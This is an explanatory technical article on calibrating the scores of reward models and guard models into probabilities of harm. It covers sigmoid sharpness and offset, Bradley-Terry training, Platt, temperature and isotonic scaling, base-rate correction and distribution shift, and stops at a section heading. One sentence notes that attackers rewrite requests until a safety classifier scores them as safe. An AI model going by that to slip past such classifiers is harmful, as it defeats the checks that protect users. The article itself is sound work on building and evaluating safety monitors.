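# Turning Safety and Reward Scores into Probabilities: Calibration and the Choice of Sharpness

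## How a score becomes a probability, and what sharpness does

Developers of large language models use automatic scorers to decide which answers a system may show and which behaviour further training should reinforce. A scorer reads a prompt, an answer or both, and outputs a number. These numbers have an order but no natural unit. An answer with a score of 2 may be safer than one with a score of 1, but an operator cannot tell from either score whether one such answer in four is harmful or one in fifty. Many systems therefore pass the score through the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and treat the result as a probability of safety or harm. A scale factor, the sharpness, sets how steeply the curve rises and therefore how large the estimated risk is. Calibration is the agreement between these probabilities and the frequencies that people later observe,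 which the sigmoid alone does not guarantee.

### Reward models, guard models and raw scores

A reward model scores answers, usually after training on human comparisons. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually build one by adding a small linear layer to a language model. This layer turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number. Developers then train a second model to produce answers that score highly.

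A guard model is a language model that classifies prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. *ProGuard* (2025) formally describes it as taking a user's query, optionally the response, and a fixed list of harm categories, and returning a label for each text, plus a category if the label is "unsafe". The label is also based on a number. For a model that answers with one of two option letters, *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) computes this number as the logarithm of the ratio of the two letters' probabilities.

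The raw score, r, is the unnormalised number that a reward model or classifier gives a text; here a higher r means a safer text. Raw scores from different models can be on very different scales. *RewardBench* (2024), a test suite for reward models, recorded different models' scores on the same data. One family of models gave only large negative numbers, because their scores are sums of log-probabilities over the whole answer. The ordinary classifiers' scores mostly did not follow the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 that would suit reinforcement learning. In a more extreme case, from *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the same measure of occupational bias, in score points, was 26.975 for one reward model (Eurus-RM-7B) and 0.002 for another (ArmoRM). The paper attributes this gap to scale, not bias. Treated as score differences and put through an unscaled sigmoid,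 the first number would give a probability about two parts in a trillion below 1, and the second would give 0.5005.

### The sigmoid, the sharpness and the offset

The sigmoid is the function sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The conversion from score to probability is

p(safe) = sigmoid(kappa × r + b),

and the estimated risk is 1 − p(safe). The sharpness, kappa, is a positive number; the offset, b, can have either sign. To see what each does, apply the inverse of the sigmoid to both sides. That inverse is the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), also known as the log-odds because p/(1 − p) is the odds. The equation becomes

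logit(p(safe)) = kappa × r + b.

On the log-odds scale, the relation is a straight line with slope kappa. Each additional unit of score adds kappa to the log-odds of safety, which multiplies the odds by exp(kappa). This factor is about 1.6 at kappa = 0.5 and about 7.4 at kappa = 2. The table gives the estimated risk for a few scores with b = 0.

| Raw score r | Risk at kappa = 0.5 | Risk at kappa = 1 | Risk at kappa = 2 |
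|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |

In the r = 2 row, the estimated risk falls fifteenfold even though the text and the scorer stay the same. An operator with 10,000 such answers would expect about 2,700 harmful ones under the first setting of kappa and 180 under the last. Kappa changes the estimate at every score except r = 0. Machine-learning papers often divide the score by a temperature, T = 1/kappa, instead of multiplying it by the sharpness, so a high temperature means a flat curve.

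The offset b sets the score at which the probability is one half, r = −b/kappa, and also reflects the base rate. *Logical Activation Functions* (2021) restates Bayes' rule in log-odds, as the logit before seeing evidence plus the logarithm of the likelihood ratio equals the logit after seeing it. If harm becomes rarer but the score distributions of harmful and harmless texts stay the same, only the prior logit changes, and b should change by the same amount. For example, a curve with kappa = 1 and b = 0 might fit a test set in which half the items are harmful. In traffic where 1% are harmful, the prior log-odds of safety rise from 0 to 4.6, so b should also rise by 4.6, which lowers the risk at r = 2 from 0.12 to about 0.0014. This problem arises in practice because many benchmarks, including Hu's, deliberately balance harmful and harmless items.

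### What comparisons can and cannot fix

Most reward models learn from pairs: an annotator sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better. The Bradley-Terry model connects those choices to scores. Each answer has a strength exp(r), and its chance of winning is its share of the total strength, exp(r₁)/(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). Divide top and bottom by exp(r₁) and the result is

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = sigmoid(r₁ − r₂).

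Training minimises the average of −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected). As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, this is logistic regression on reward differences, and the resulting model is "not an absolute measurement device".

Comparisons between answers don't fix the zero point of the scores, because adding 5 to every score leaves every difference, and so every win probability, unchanged. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, notes that a modeller must impose an extra constraint to pick one solution, for example that all scores sum to zero. The problem is worse for language models, because annotators compare answers to the same prompt. The unknown constant can therefore differ from prompt to prompt, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. Suppose two answers to one prompt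 score 3 and 1, and two answers to another score −4 and −6. Both pairs differ by 2, so the better answer wins with probability 0.88 in each. But if we apply a sigmoid to each score and read the result as a probability of safety, the two winners get 0.95 and 0.02, and nothing in the training data supports that contrast. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that scores can be meaningfully compared only between items connected by similar training comparisons. If annotators only compared poems with other poems, for example, the model's scores give no basis for ranking a poem against a medical answer.

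The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix the zero point of the scores, but it does pull them towards a definite spread, because doubling every score changes the predicted win probabilities. The loss favours the spread that matches how often annotators agreed. If a model was trained with this loss and fits its comparisons well, a difference of 2 between two scores indicates how often annotators would prefer the higher-scoring response. Some models are trained differently, such as ArmoRM, which predicts 19 separate ratings and combines them into a total.

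Scores trained on labels have a fixed zero, which scores trained on comparisons lack. Wang and colleagues show that if each answer has its own yes-or-no label and training minimises log loss, the ideal score is already the logit of the probability that the answer is good, so the right conversion uses kappa = 1 and b = 0. For comparison-trained scores, they propose choosing a reference answer for each prompt, such as a canned refusal, and taking the sigmoid of r minus the reference's score. This gives the probability of a definite event, that the answer would be preferred to the reference, but not the probability that the answer is harmless.

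### Other curves

The sigmoid is one of several link functions, which connect a score to a probability. Another, the probit, uses the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, finds the two extremely close once the logit (sigmoid) coefficients are about 1.7 times the probit ones. They are close in absolute terms, but the ratio between them grows in the tail, which matters to an operator who cares about rare harm. With that scaling, both give a risk of 0.12 when kappa × r is 2, but at 4 the sigmoid gives 0.018 and the probit 0.009, and at 6 the sigmoid's risk is about twelve times the probit's.

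The complementary log-log link, p = 1 − exp(−exp(z)), approaches 1 much faster than it approaches 0. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) notes that it is therefore not symmetric in success and failure, so modelling "safe" and modelling "unsafe" give different curves. With the sigmoid, swapping the two only changes the sign of z. *On the Predictive Properties of Binary Link Functions* (2015) conjectures that the common links are about equivalent for prediction, and the choice does seem minor for sorting items into two classes. In the tails, though, there are few harmful outcomes to fit, so the data rarely show which link is right, and a very small estimated risk depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

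### Checking a probability against outcomes

Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, state the standard definition of calibration for rewards. A reward is calibrated if, among all answers with score s, the share that are good equals s. Suppose 100 answers have a raw score of 2, and reviewers find 12 of them harmful. The three settings of kappa then compare as follows.

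| kappa | Stated risk | Gap to observed 0.12 | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.269 | 0.149 | 0.128 | 0.433 |
| 1 | 0.119 | 0.001 | 0.106 | 0.367 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.102 | 0.116 | 0.498 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is a weighted average of such gaps. The analyst sorts predictions into bins by stated probability, takes the absolute difference between the mean stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin, and weights each difference by the bin's share of the items. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), calls ECE the most common calibration measure in deep learning. A reliability diagram plots the same pairs, with stated probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis, so a calibrated model follows the diagonal. Many papers plot confidence in the chosen label instead of risk, so their diagrams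 start at 0.5. The observed frequencies are imprecise when bins hold few items. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses five bins for 200 predictions, an average of 40 per bin. With 40 items, an observed frequency near one half has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for harm, 0 for none). Log loss is the mean of −log of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. Both are lowest here at kappa = 1. The Brier score is lower for the overconfident setting than for the underconfident one, but log loss is higher, because each of the 12 harmful answers with a stated risk of 0.018 has a log loss of 4.0. Log loss for a harmful answer grows without limit as the stated risk approaches zero, while the squared difference can never exceed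 1.

A scorer can have a low ECE without any skill. If it gives every text the base rate, say 0.12, its ECE is zero, but it cannot tell one text from another. Forecasters call the quality it lacks "sharpness", which is different from kappa, the sharpness of the curve. Pal (2009), in *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration*, quotes the usual definition of sharpness as the concentration of the predictive distributions and "a property of the forecasts only". For a yes-or-no event, that means how close the predictions are to 0 and 1. Raising kappa moves them closer, but a model with widely spread scores and a small kappa can make equally concentrated predictions. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) states the forecaster's aim as the sharpest forecasts that remain calibrated. According to *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness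 for Probabilistic Models* (2025), proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score and log loss, combine calibration and sharpness in one number.

Among real moderation models, the best calibrated are not always the most useful. Of the five models Hu ranks, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest ECE, 0.127, but misses 54% of harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B has an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones because it confidently flags nearly everything. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that two guard models, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, are among the strongest classifiers in its tests but give less reliable confidence estimates.

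None of these measures can be interpreted until the event is defined. "A 12% risk" may refer to a reviewer's label, a breach of a written policy or someone being injured, and the frequencies of those can differ a great deal. The seven benchmarks in Hu's collection don't share one definition. BeaverTails counts an exchange as unsafe if any of 14 kinds of harm is present, while the labels in the Ethics set mark whether an action is immoral. In ToxiGen, human raters score toxicity from 1 to 5. Hu counts 4 and 5 as harmful and drops the 3s, which removes the doubtful cases from the frequency that the probability has to match. The event also depends on the policy. Jiang and colleagues built a reward model that takes the policy as input along with the conversation. On answers that broke a single rule, it flagged 84.3% under the strict policy, and replacing that rule with a permissive one lowered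 the rate for the same answers by 70.8 percentage points. Every label in these data sets describes a text, and none records an injury that followed from it.

### When the sharpness matters

Suppose an operator withholds any answer whose p(safe) falls below a cutoff t. Since the logit is an increasing function, p(safe) < t holds exactly when kappa × r + b < logit(t), that is, when

r < (logit(t) − b)/kappa.

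With b = 0, the cutoff on the raw score is logit(t)/kappa, which is 2.20 at t = 0.9 and kappa = 1. Doubling kappa at the same t lowers the cutoff to 1.10, so the system now shows answers with scores between 1.10 and 2.20 that it used to withhold. Raising t to 0.988 restores the original cutoff; with kappa = 0.5, a t of 0.75 gives that same cutoff. Kappa and t affect a filter of this kind only through the cutoff, so a disagreement about kappa is a disagreement about where to put the cutoff. Rounding is the exception. Once kappa × r passes about 37, ordinary 64-bit arithmetic rounds p(safe) to exactly 1, so texts beyond that point tie.

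When t = 0.5, the logit is zero, so kappa has no effect on the decision. For example, in Hu's experiment with six general-purpose language models acting as moderators, fitting one temperature per model cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but changed no decisions. It also kept the items in the same order of confidence, so it could not improve the choice of which ones to send to human reviewers.

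The equivalence no longer holds once a system does arithmetic with the probabilities. Suppose text A has two passages that each score 1, and text B has one that scores 4 and one that scores −1. At kappa = 1, B has the higher average risk, 0.37 against 0.27 for A. At kappa = 0.25, A has the higher average risk, 0.44 against 0.42 for B. A small kappa keeps the sigmoid nearly straight, so the ranking follows the average score, which is higher (safer) for B. A large kappa pushes each passage's risk towards 0 or 1, so the ranking follows the number of bad passages. Changing the cutoff on the average risk cannot reverse this change in order. Sums behave the same way, and methods that add up risks token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) contain many such terms. The order of operations also matters. For passages with logits of 6 and −1, the sigmoid of the average is 0.92, while the average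 of the sigmoids is 0.63.

The choice of sharpness also affects comparisons based on products of probabilities. Wang and colleagues compare an answer that beats its reference with probability 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.9 on harmlessness with another whose probabilities are 0.45 and 0.99. The log-odds sum to 4.39 for both answers, but the products of the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45. These products estimate the chance of being good on both counts if the two judgements are independent. Halving all the log-odds reduces the first answer's advantage in the product from a factor of 1.8 to 1.3, while doubling them increases it to 2.4.

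Jiang and colleagues multiply a safety probability by a helpfulness score and train on the product. When they rescaled the safety logits, the balance between safety and helpfulness changed. Raising kappa can shift this balance first one way and then the other. Suppose one answer has a safety score of 1 and a helpfulness score of 0.9, and a safer answer has scores of 3 and 0.7. The first answer has the higher product at kappa = 0.25, but the second is narrowly higher at kappa = 1. At kappa = 2 the first is higher again, because both safety probabilities are close enough to 1 that the difference in helpfulness matters more.

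Each model needs its own sharpness before its probabilities can be compared with another model's. Hu's best-fitting temperatures range from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, which correspond to sharpnesses of 0.37 and 0.11 applied to the models' own log-odds. After this correction, an original confidence of 0.99 becomes about 0.85 for OLMo and 0.62 for Llama, so applying one cutoff to the uncorrected numbers would hold the two models to different standards.

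In the last case, which is the most common in practice, the operator sets the cutoff by how bad each kind of error is. An operator who considers a harmful answer ten times as bad as a needless refusal should withhold an answer when 10 × risk exceeds 1 × (1 − risk), that is, when the risk is above 1/11, or about 0.09. Because this ratio fixes the cutoff, the operator can't move it to make up for a wrong kappa. At the three settings in the first table, an answer with r = 2 has a risk of 0.27 (kappa = 0.5), 0.12 (kappa = 1) or 0.02 (kappa = 2), so the operator would withhold it at the first two settings and show it at the third.

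## Fitting the curve to outcomes: Platt scaling and its successors

If reviewers have labelled a sample of answers as safe or harmful, an analyst can choose the sharpness, kappa, and the offset, b, that best predict those labels. The method comes from work on support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with a boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest training examples. For each new item, the classifier outputs a number, f, whose sign gives the class and whose size grows with the item's distance from the boundary. Like a reward score, f can be used to rank items but has no unit.

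### Platt scaling

Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, wanted probabilities from these machines so that a larger system could weigh the costs of errors and combine several classifiers. Training a classifier with a sigmoid output and log loss from the start would give probabilities directly, but the result would no longer depend on only a small subset of the training examples, which is what keeps a support vector machine compact. Platt left the machine unchanged and fitted a sigmoid to its outputs afterwards:

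P(positive) = 1/(1 + exp(A × f + B)).

This is the curve from the previous section, with "safe" as the positive class, r in place of f, A = −kappa, and B = −b.

Platt chose this shape after looking at the outputs within each class, which fell off roughly exponentially. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds depend on f only through the ratio of the two classes' densities. The ratio of two exponentials is the exponential of a linear function of f, so the log-odds form a straight line. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, reach the same curve from a different assumption. If the scores in both classes follow normal curves with the same variance, then

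kappa = (mean score of safe texts − mean score of harmful texts)/variance,

and with equal numbers in each class the probability is one half midway between the means. Means of +1 and −1 with a variance of 4 give a kappa of 0.5. The right sharpness therefore depends on how far apart a scorer places the two classes relative to the spread within each. If the variances differ, the log-odds gain a squared term and the curve bends back at one end, so that beyond some point a higher score would mean a higher risk. Platt objected to such fits for this reason, and because the outputs he saw were far from normal.

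The fit minimises log loss, the sum over labelled items of −[t × log(p) + (1 − t) × log(1 − p)]. Platt set the target t to (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for positive items and 1/(N₋ + 2) for negative ones, instead of the usual 1 and 0, where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of positive and negative items. These are the probabilities that Laplace's rule of succession gives for a positive next item after a run of only positive or only negative items. The change matters most in small samples. Suppose ten safe answers all score 2 and ten harmful ones all score −2. With targets of 1 and 0, every increase in kappa lowers the log loss, so no best value exists. With Platt's targets of 11/12 and 1/12, the best kappa is log(11)/2, or 1.2, and the risk at r = 2 is 0.083 instead of approaching zero.

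The curve must be fitted to labelled items that the scorer did not train on. Training a support vector machine places many examples at exactly f = 1 or f = −1, a pattern that new items won't show. *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) describes the extreme case, in which a model separates its training set perfectly and the fitted sigmoid becomes a step from 0 to 1. Platt proposed either reserving 30% of the data for the sigmoid or splitting the data into three parts, training on two, scoring the third, and repeating until every part has been scored. An operator who downloads a finished reward model needs new labelled answers to fit the curve.

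Platt's published pseudocode contained a bug. Lin, Lin and Weng (2007), in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, found that its loss calculation used one target value for every item instead of each item's own. It also subtracted p from 1 when p was already very close to 1. At A × f + B = −64, ordinary double-precision arithmetic returns exactly zero for 1 − p, although the true value is about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁸, and the logarithm of zero is infinite. The repair is to rewrite the loss. With z = kappa × r + b, it equals

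(1 − t) × z + log(1 + exp(−z)) when z is at least 0, and

−t × z + log(1 + exp(z)) when z is negative.

Neither form contains 1 − p or the exponential of a large positive number. Lin and colleagues also proved that the loss is convex, so every local minimum is a global one. They replaced Platt's optimiser, which could stop short of the best fit, with Newton's method and a check on each step. After fixing the bug in Platt's version, they compared the two on 110 fitting problems from each of two data sets. Both reached the same loss on one set, but on the other Platt's version averaged 589 overflow errors and a final loss of 158.62, against 157.83 for theirs. That loss is only half a percent lower, but an analyst who uses Platt's original code also copies the bug.

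### A worked fit

Suppose reviewers label 100 answers at each of three raw scores and find that 27 are safe at r = −2, 50 at r = 0 and 73 at r = 2. An operator has been using kappa = 1 and b = 0.

The log loss is lowest where its slope is zero. Its slope with respect to kappa is the average of r × (p − y), where p is the stated probability of safety and y is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for a harmful one. The answers at r = 0 drop out of this average. The two other groups lead to the same equation, sigmoid(2 × kappa) = 0.73, so

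kappa = log(0.73/0.27)/2 = 0.497.

The slope with respect to b is the average of p − y. It is zero at b = 0 because half of the 300 answers are safe and the stated probabilities also average one half, so the two-parameter fit leaves the offset b at 0. Starting from 1, Newton's method moves kappa to 0.28, then 0.48, then 0.497. Platt's smoothed targets, here 151/152 and 1/152, would change the fitted kappa only to 0.490.

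| | Observed | kappa = 1 | kappa = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share safe at r = −2 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Share safe at r = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share safe at r = 2 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Log loss | | 0.676 | 0.620 |
| ECE | | 0.10 | below 0.001 |

Giving every answer a probability of 0.5 would produce a log loss of 0.693. No other curve could do noticeably better than 0.620, because answers with the same score have mixed outcomes. Overconfidence at kappa = 1 therefore loses about three quarters of the improvement these scores can offer.

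With 300 labels, the standard error of kappa is about 0.08, which gives a 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.65. Halving the standard error would take four times as many labels. The uncertainty matters most outside the range of the data. At r = 4, the fitted curve gives a risk of 0.12, but the two ends of the interval give 0.20 and 0.07. All three numbers also depend on the assumption that the straight line in log-odds continues beyond r = 2, where the sample has no labels to test it.

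### Temperature scaling

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) removed the offset and fitted only the temperature. Their networks output one score, or logit, per class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by dividing each score's exponential by the sum of all the exponentials. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same T before applying the softmax. With two classes, the softmax is the sigmoid of the difference between the two scores, so the method is Platt scaling with b = 0 and kappa = 1/T. The worked fit above has T = 2.01. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the method also works for an operator who receives only probabilities, because dividing the logarithms of those probabilities by T gives the same result.

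Guo and colleagues measured the calibration of image and text classifiers before and after several corrections. The table gives some of their ECE values, in percent. Matrix scaling generalises Platt scaling by letting every class score affect every other.

| Task | Uncorrected | Temperature | Isotonic | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 100 classes (CIFAR-100, ResNet 110) | 16.53 | 1.26 | 4.99 | 25.49 |
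| Bird photographs, 200 species | 9.19 | 1.85 | 5.22 | 21.13 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 6.63 | 1.84 | 1.65 | 1.84 |
| News articles, 8 categories (Reuters) | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.15 | 1.58 |

With hundreds of classes, matrix scaling has tens of thousands of parameters and overfits so badly that it makes calibration worse. People often cite this paper as evidence that a one-parameter method beats more flexible ones. For safety scores, though, the relevant results are those for film reviews, the only two-class task in the experiment, where the methods perform almost equally well. On the news articles, which were well calibrated from the start, every correction in the table made the ECE slightly worse.

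Neural networks seem to have needed more correction as they grew larger. In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks were well calibrated without adjustment. Guo and colleagues offer a possible explanation, which they don't claim to have proved. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. In one of their training runs, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on the test set got worse.

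Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the method for calibration. Mattei and Loureiro trace it to the statistician Cox, who in 1958 fitted the same multiplier to test whether yes-or-no forecasts were calibrated. A fitted value of 1 means that the forecasts are neither too extreme nor too close to 50%. A value above 1 means that the probabilities, in Cox's words, "show the right general pattern of variation, but do not vary enough". Mattei and Loureiro also prove that the log loss has exactly one minimum if the labelled sample contains at least one misclassified item. If it contains none, the loss keeps falling as kappa grows, and the fit would make every probability 0 or 1. This can easily happen with a small sample and a good classifier. They suggest either capping kappa at 1, so that the correction cannot make the model more confident, or smoothing the fit as Platt did.

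Because temperature scaling has no offset, it can correct a scorer that is overconfident or underconfident but not one that systematically favours one class. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes b as the part of Platt scaling that corrects systematic over- or under-prediction. Suppose the shares of safe answers in the worked fit had been 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88 at the same three scores. The best single-parameter curve has kappa = 0.40 and gives 0.31, 0.50 and 0.69, about 0.2 too low everywhere. Fitting it lowers the log loss from 0.729 to 0.644 but leaves the ECE at 0.20. Platt scaling, with kappa = 0.5 and b = 1, matches all three shares almost exactly and has a log loss of 0.548. Reward models trained on comparisons have an arbitrary zero, so temperature scaling alone is a poor choice for turning one answer's score into a probability of harm. It works better on the difference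 between two answers' scores. It is also a common correction for guard models. *UniGuard* (2026), for example, tunes a temperature for each guard model it compares.

### Isotonic regression and beta calibration

Isotonic regression drops the sigmoid and requires only that the probability never falls as the score rises. Among all such functions, it picks the one with the smallest squared error on the labelled sample. A simple procedure, the pair-adjacent violators algorithm, finds it:

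1. Sort the labelled answers by score, and treat each as a block whose value is its label, 1 for safe and 0 for harmful.
2. Wherever a block's value is at least as high as that of the next block up, merge the two and give the merged block the average of its labels.
3. Repeat until the values rise from each block to the next.

For example, six answers in order of score might have labels 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third are in the wrong order, so they merge into a block with value 1/2. That is higher than the fourth answer's 0, so the fourth answer joins the block, lowering its value to 1/3. The last two answers merge at 1. The fitted probabilities of safety are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1.

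Isotonic regression can repair any distortion that keeps the order of the risks. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that support vector machines and boosted decision trees (which add up many small trees) give values bunched in the middle of the range, which a sigmoid spreads out correctly. Naive Bayes, a classifier that treats every feature as independent evidence, pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1. Platt's sigmoid improved the calibration of those probabilities, but isotonic regression did better because the sigmoid was the wrong shape for that distortion.

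This flexibility also lets isotonic regression overfit, as it did when it gave the two answers above a probability of safety of exactly 1 based on two labels. If one later answer in that range is harmful, its log loss is infinite. To find out how many labels each method needs, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana trained classifiers on eight problems and fitted both corrections to samples of 32 to 8,192 cases. Below roughly 200 to 1,000 cases, depending on the classifier, Platt scaling had the lower squared error for all nine types of classifier. From 1,000 cases up, isotonic regression was as good or better. For classifiers that were already well calibrated, both methods made predictions worse when the sample was small and improved them little when it was large.

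These counts come from problems in which between 3% and 53% of cases were positive. When harm is rarer, the number of harmful examples limits the fit more than the total number of examples does. If 1% of answers are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten harmful ones, too few to determine an isotonic curve in the range of scores that matters.

Beta calibration sits between the two methods. Kull and colleagues object that Platt's sigmoid can damage probabilities that were already correct, because no choice of its parameters leaves a number between 0 and 1 unchanged. Their replacement takes a probability p and computes

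logit(corrected p) = a₁ × log(p) − a₂ × log(1 − p) + c.

Here a₁ sets the sharpness near 0, a₂ sets it near 1 and c is an offset. An analyst can fit all three with ordinary logistic regression on two inputs, log(p) and −log(1 − p). When a₁ = a₂ = 1 and c = 0, the formula returns p unchanged. When a₁ = a₂, it is Platt scaling applied to the log-odds of p instead of p itself. An analyst who works on the log-odds scale therefore already avoids their objection. The third parameter helps when a scorer is overconfident about harm but not about safety, or vice versa.

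Kull and colleagues also give a case where a single sharpness is exactly right. If a Naive Bayes classifier receives k copies of the same calibrated feature, it counts the evidence k times, which multiplies the log-odds by k. With three copies, a correct probability of 0.8 becomes 0.985, and a kappa of 1/3 brings it back to 0.8.

None of these methods can improve how the scores rank texts. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling with a positive kappa, and beta calibration with positive exponents leave the ranking unchanged, and isotonic regression can only add ties. These methods also give the same probability to every text with the same score. If 5% of English answers and 35% of Polish answers at some score are harmful, and the sample has equal numbers of both, the fitted risk is 20%, which is correct on average but too high for English and too low for Polish.

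### Correcting for a changed share of harmful items

A curve fitted to a balanced sample overstates the risk in traffic where harm is rare, but an operator can correct it without new labels. Write L(r) for the likelihood ratio, the density of score r among harmful texts divided by its density among harmless ones. Bayes' rule then gives

odds of harm at r = (share harmful/share harmless) × L(r).

The fitted curve contains the shares of the labelled sample. If L(r) is the same in the traffic, dividing the equation for the traffic by the equation for the sample removes it:

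odds in traffic = odds from the fit × (traffic share ratio)/(sample share ratio).

Suppose a curve fitted to a balanced sample gives a text a 0.9 probability of being harmful, but only 1% of traffic is harmful. The fitted odds are 0.9/0.1, or 9. The ratio of harmful to harmless texts is 1 in the sample and 1/99 in the traffic, so the corrected odds are 9/99, or about 0.091. The corrected probability is 0.091/1.091, or about 0.08.

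A count of texts confirms this. Of 100,000 texts, 1,000 are harmful and 99,000 are harmless. Odds of 9 in a balanced sample mean that this score is nine times as common among harmful texts as among harmless ones, for instance 9% against 1%. The traffic then has 90 harmful and 990 harmless texts with this score, so the share that is harmful is 90/1,080, or 0.083. A text needs a fitted probability of 0.99 to reach even odds in this traffic.

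On the log-odds scale, this is the shift of 4.6 in b from the previous section, and kappa stays the same. Kull and colleagues note that an operator who only needs a decision can leave the probabilities alone and move the cutoff by the equivalent amount. The operator still needs to know what share of the traffic is harmful. If it is 0.5% instead of 1%, the risk in the example is 0.04, and if it is 2%, the risk is 0.16.

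The correction assumes that the score distribution within each class stays the same, but in moderation both distributions can change. The harmless items in a test set may be bland, while real users ask about medication doses or write crime fiction, which get scores closer to those of harmful texts. If 3% of harmless texts in the traffic had the score in question instead of 1%, the risk would be 90/3,060, or 0.03. Attackers change the distribution for harmful texts by rewriting their requests until they score as safe.

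A sample needs the correction if the analyst added harmful texts because they were harmful, since the fitted risk at every score is then too high. If the analyst instead labelled extra texts from a range of scores, whatever their class, the share of harmful texts at each score still matches the traffic and no correction is needed. Sampling by score is therefore a good way to find more harmful examples when harm is rare.

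### Fitted curves on new data

Guo and colleagues assume that the labelled sample and the later data come from the same distribution. The base-rate correction handles one departure from this assumption, called label shift. Another is covariate shift, in which the mix of texts changes but the probability of harm for any given text does not. An analyst can then give more weight to the kinds of labelled text that are more common in the traffic than in the sample, provided the sample contains every kind. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that judge other models' answers, tests the two assumptions separately. It also warns that the failure of one weighting procedure doesn't prove that the relation between texts and labels has changed.

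When the new data differ in ways the analyst did not foresee, a fitted temperature often does little. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted temperatures on clear satellite images and tested them on images with simulated cloud. For one model, at the third level of cloud, the ECE was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after it. At heavier cloud, the correction made the ECE worse but still improved the log loss.

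*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures on one collection of chest X-rays and applied them to another. ECE improved marginally at best, and confidence in wrong diagnoses rose for all four combinations of model and disease. That rise was inevitable because the temperatures were below 1, which raises confidence in every prediction, right or wrong. It still shows a weakness of using ECE alone. Because ECE averages over mostly correct predictions, it can improve while the wrong ones become more misleading. The authors recommend reporting the confidence of wrong predictions alongside ECE.

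The evidence closest to content moderation comes from *Baszta* (2026), a Polish classifier that scores several categories of harm. Its developers fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on data like the training data, then tested the classifier on a different Polish collection. They measured the average F1 over categories, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items caught. At a cutoff of 0.5, the uncorrected classifier reached 0.178, Platt scaling 0.218 and isotonic regression 0.216. Cutoffs chosen for each category on the test data itself reached 0.603. The scores therefore still separated harmful from harmless texts fairly well, but the fitted curves placed 0.5 at the wrong score.

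*Baszta* also reports a success for temperature scaling, which raised the average F1 of another version of the classifier from 0.603 to 0.699 in a separate test. The two tests used different versions and protocols, and the second also involved choosing cutoffs, so they don't establish that one parameter transfers better than two. A temperature cannot reorder the texts within a category, so the gain must come from where the cutoffs fell. Because F1 measures decisions, neither test shows whether a fifth of the texts given a 20% risk were harmful. An offset could still plausibly transfer badly, because b depends partly on the share of harmful texts in the sample, which differs between collections.

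Sometimes the score lacks information that the outcome depends on. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, studied process reward models, which score a language model's partial solution to a problem, often as the probability that it will end in a correct answer. They compared these scores with how often the language model succeeded when it continued from the same point several times. The scores were too optimistic, especially for weaker models and for competition problems unlike the training data. Park and colleagues judged temperature scaling inadequate, partly because the chance of success depends on which language model continues the solution, and the scorer does not receive that as an input. They retrained the scorer's last layer on measured success rates to predict several percentiles of the success rate, such as the 10th and 50th, so that a user can act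 on a cautious estimate.

The labels can also change while the texts stay the same. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that earlier studies of shift looked only at changes in the inputs, and examines labels that record how a whole group of annotators voted. Suppose seven out of ten reviewers call each of a set of similar answers safe. If the analyst keeps only the majority label, every answer counts as safe and the fit pushes the probability towards 1, whereas the same procedure gives 0.7 if the analyst keeps all the votes.

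## A sharpness set by hand: token safety scores in SEAT

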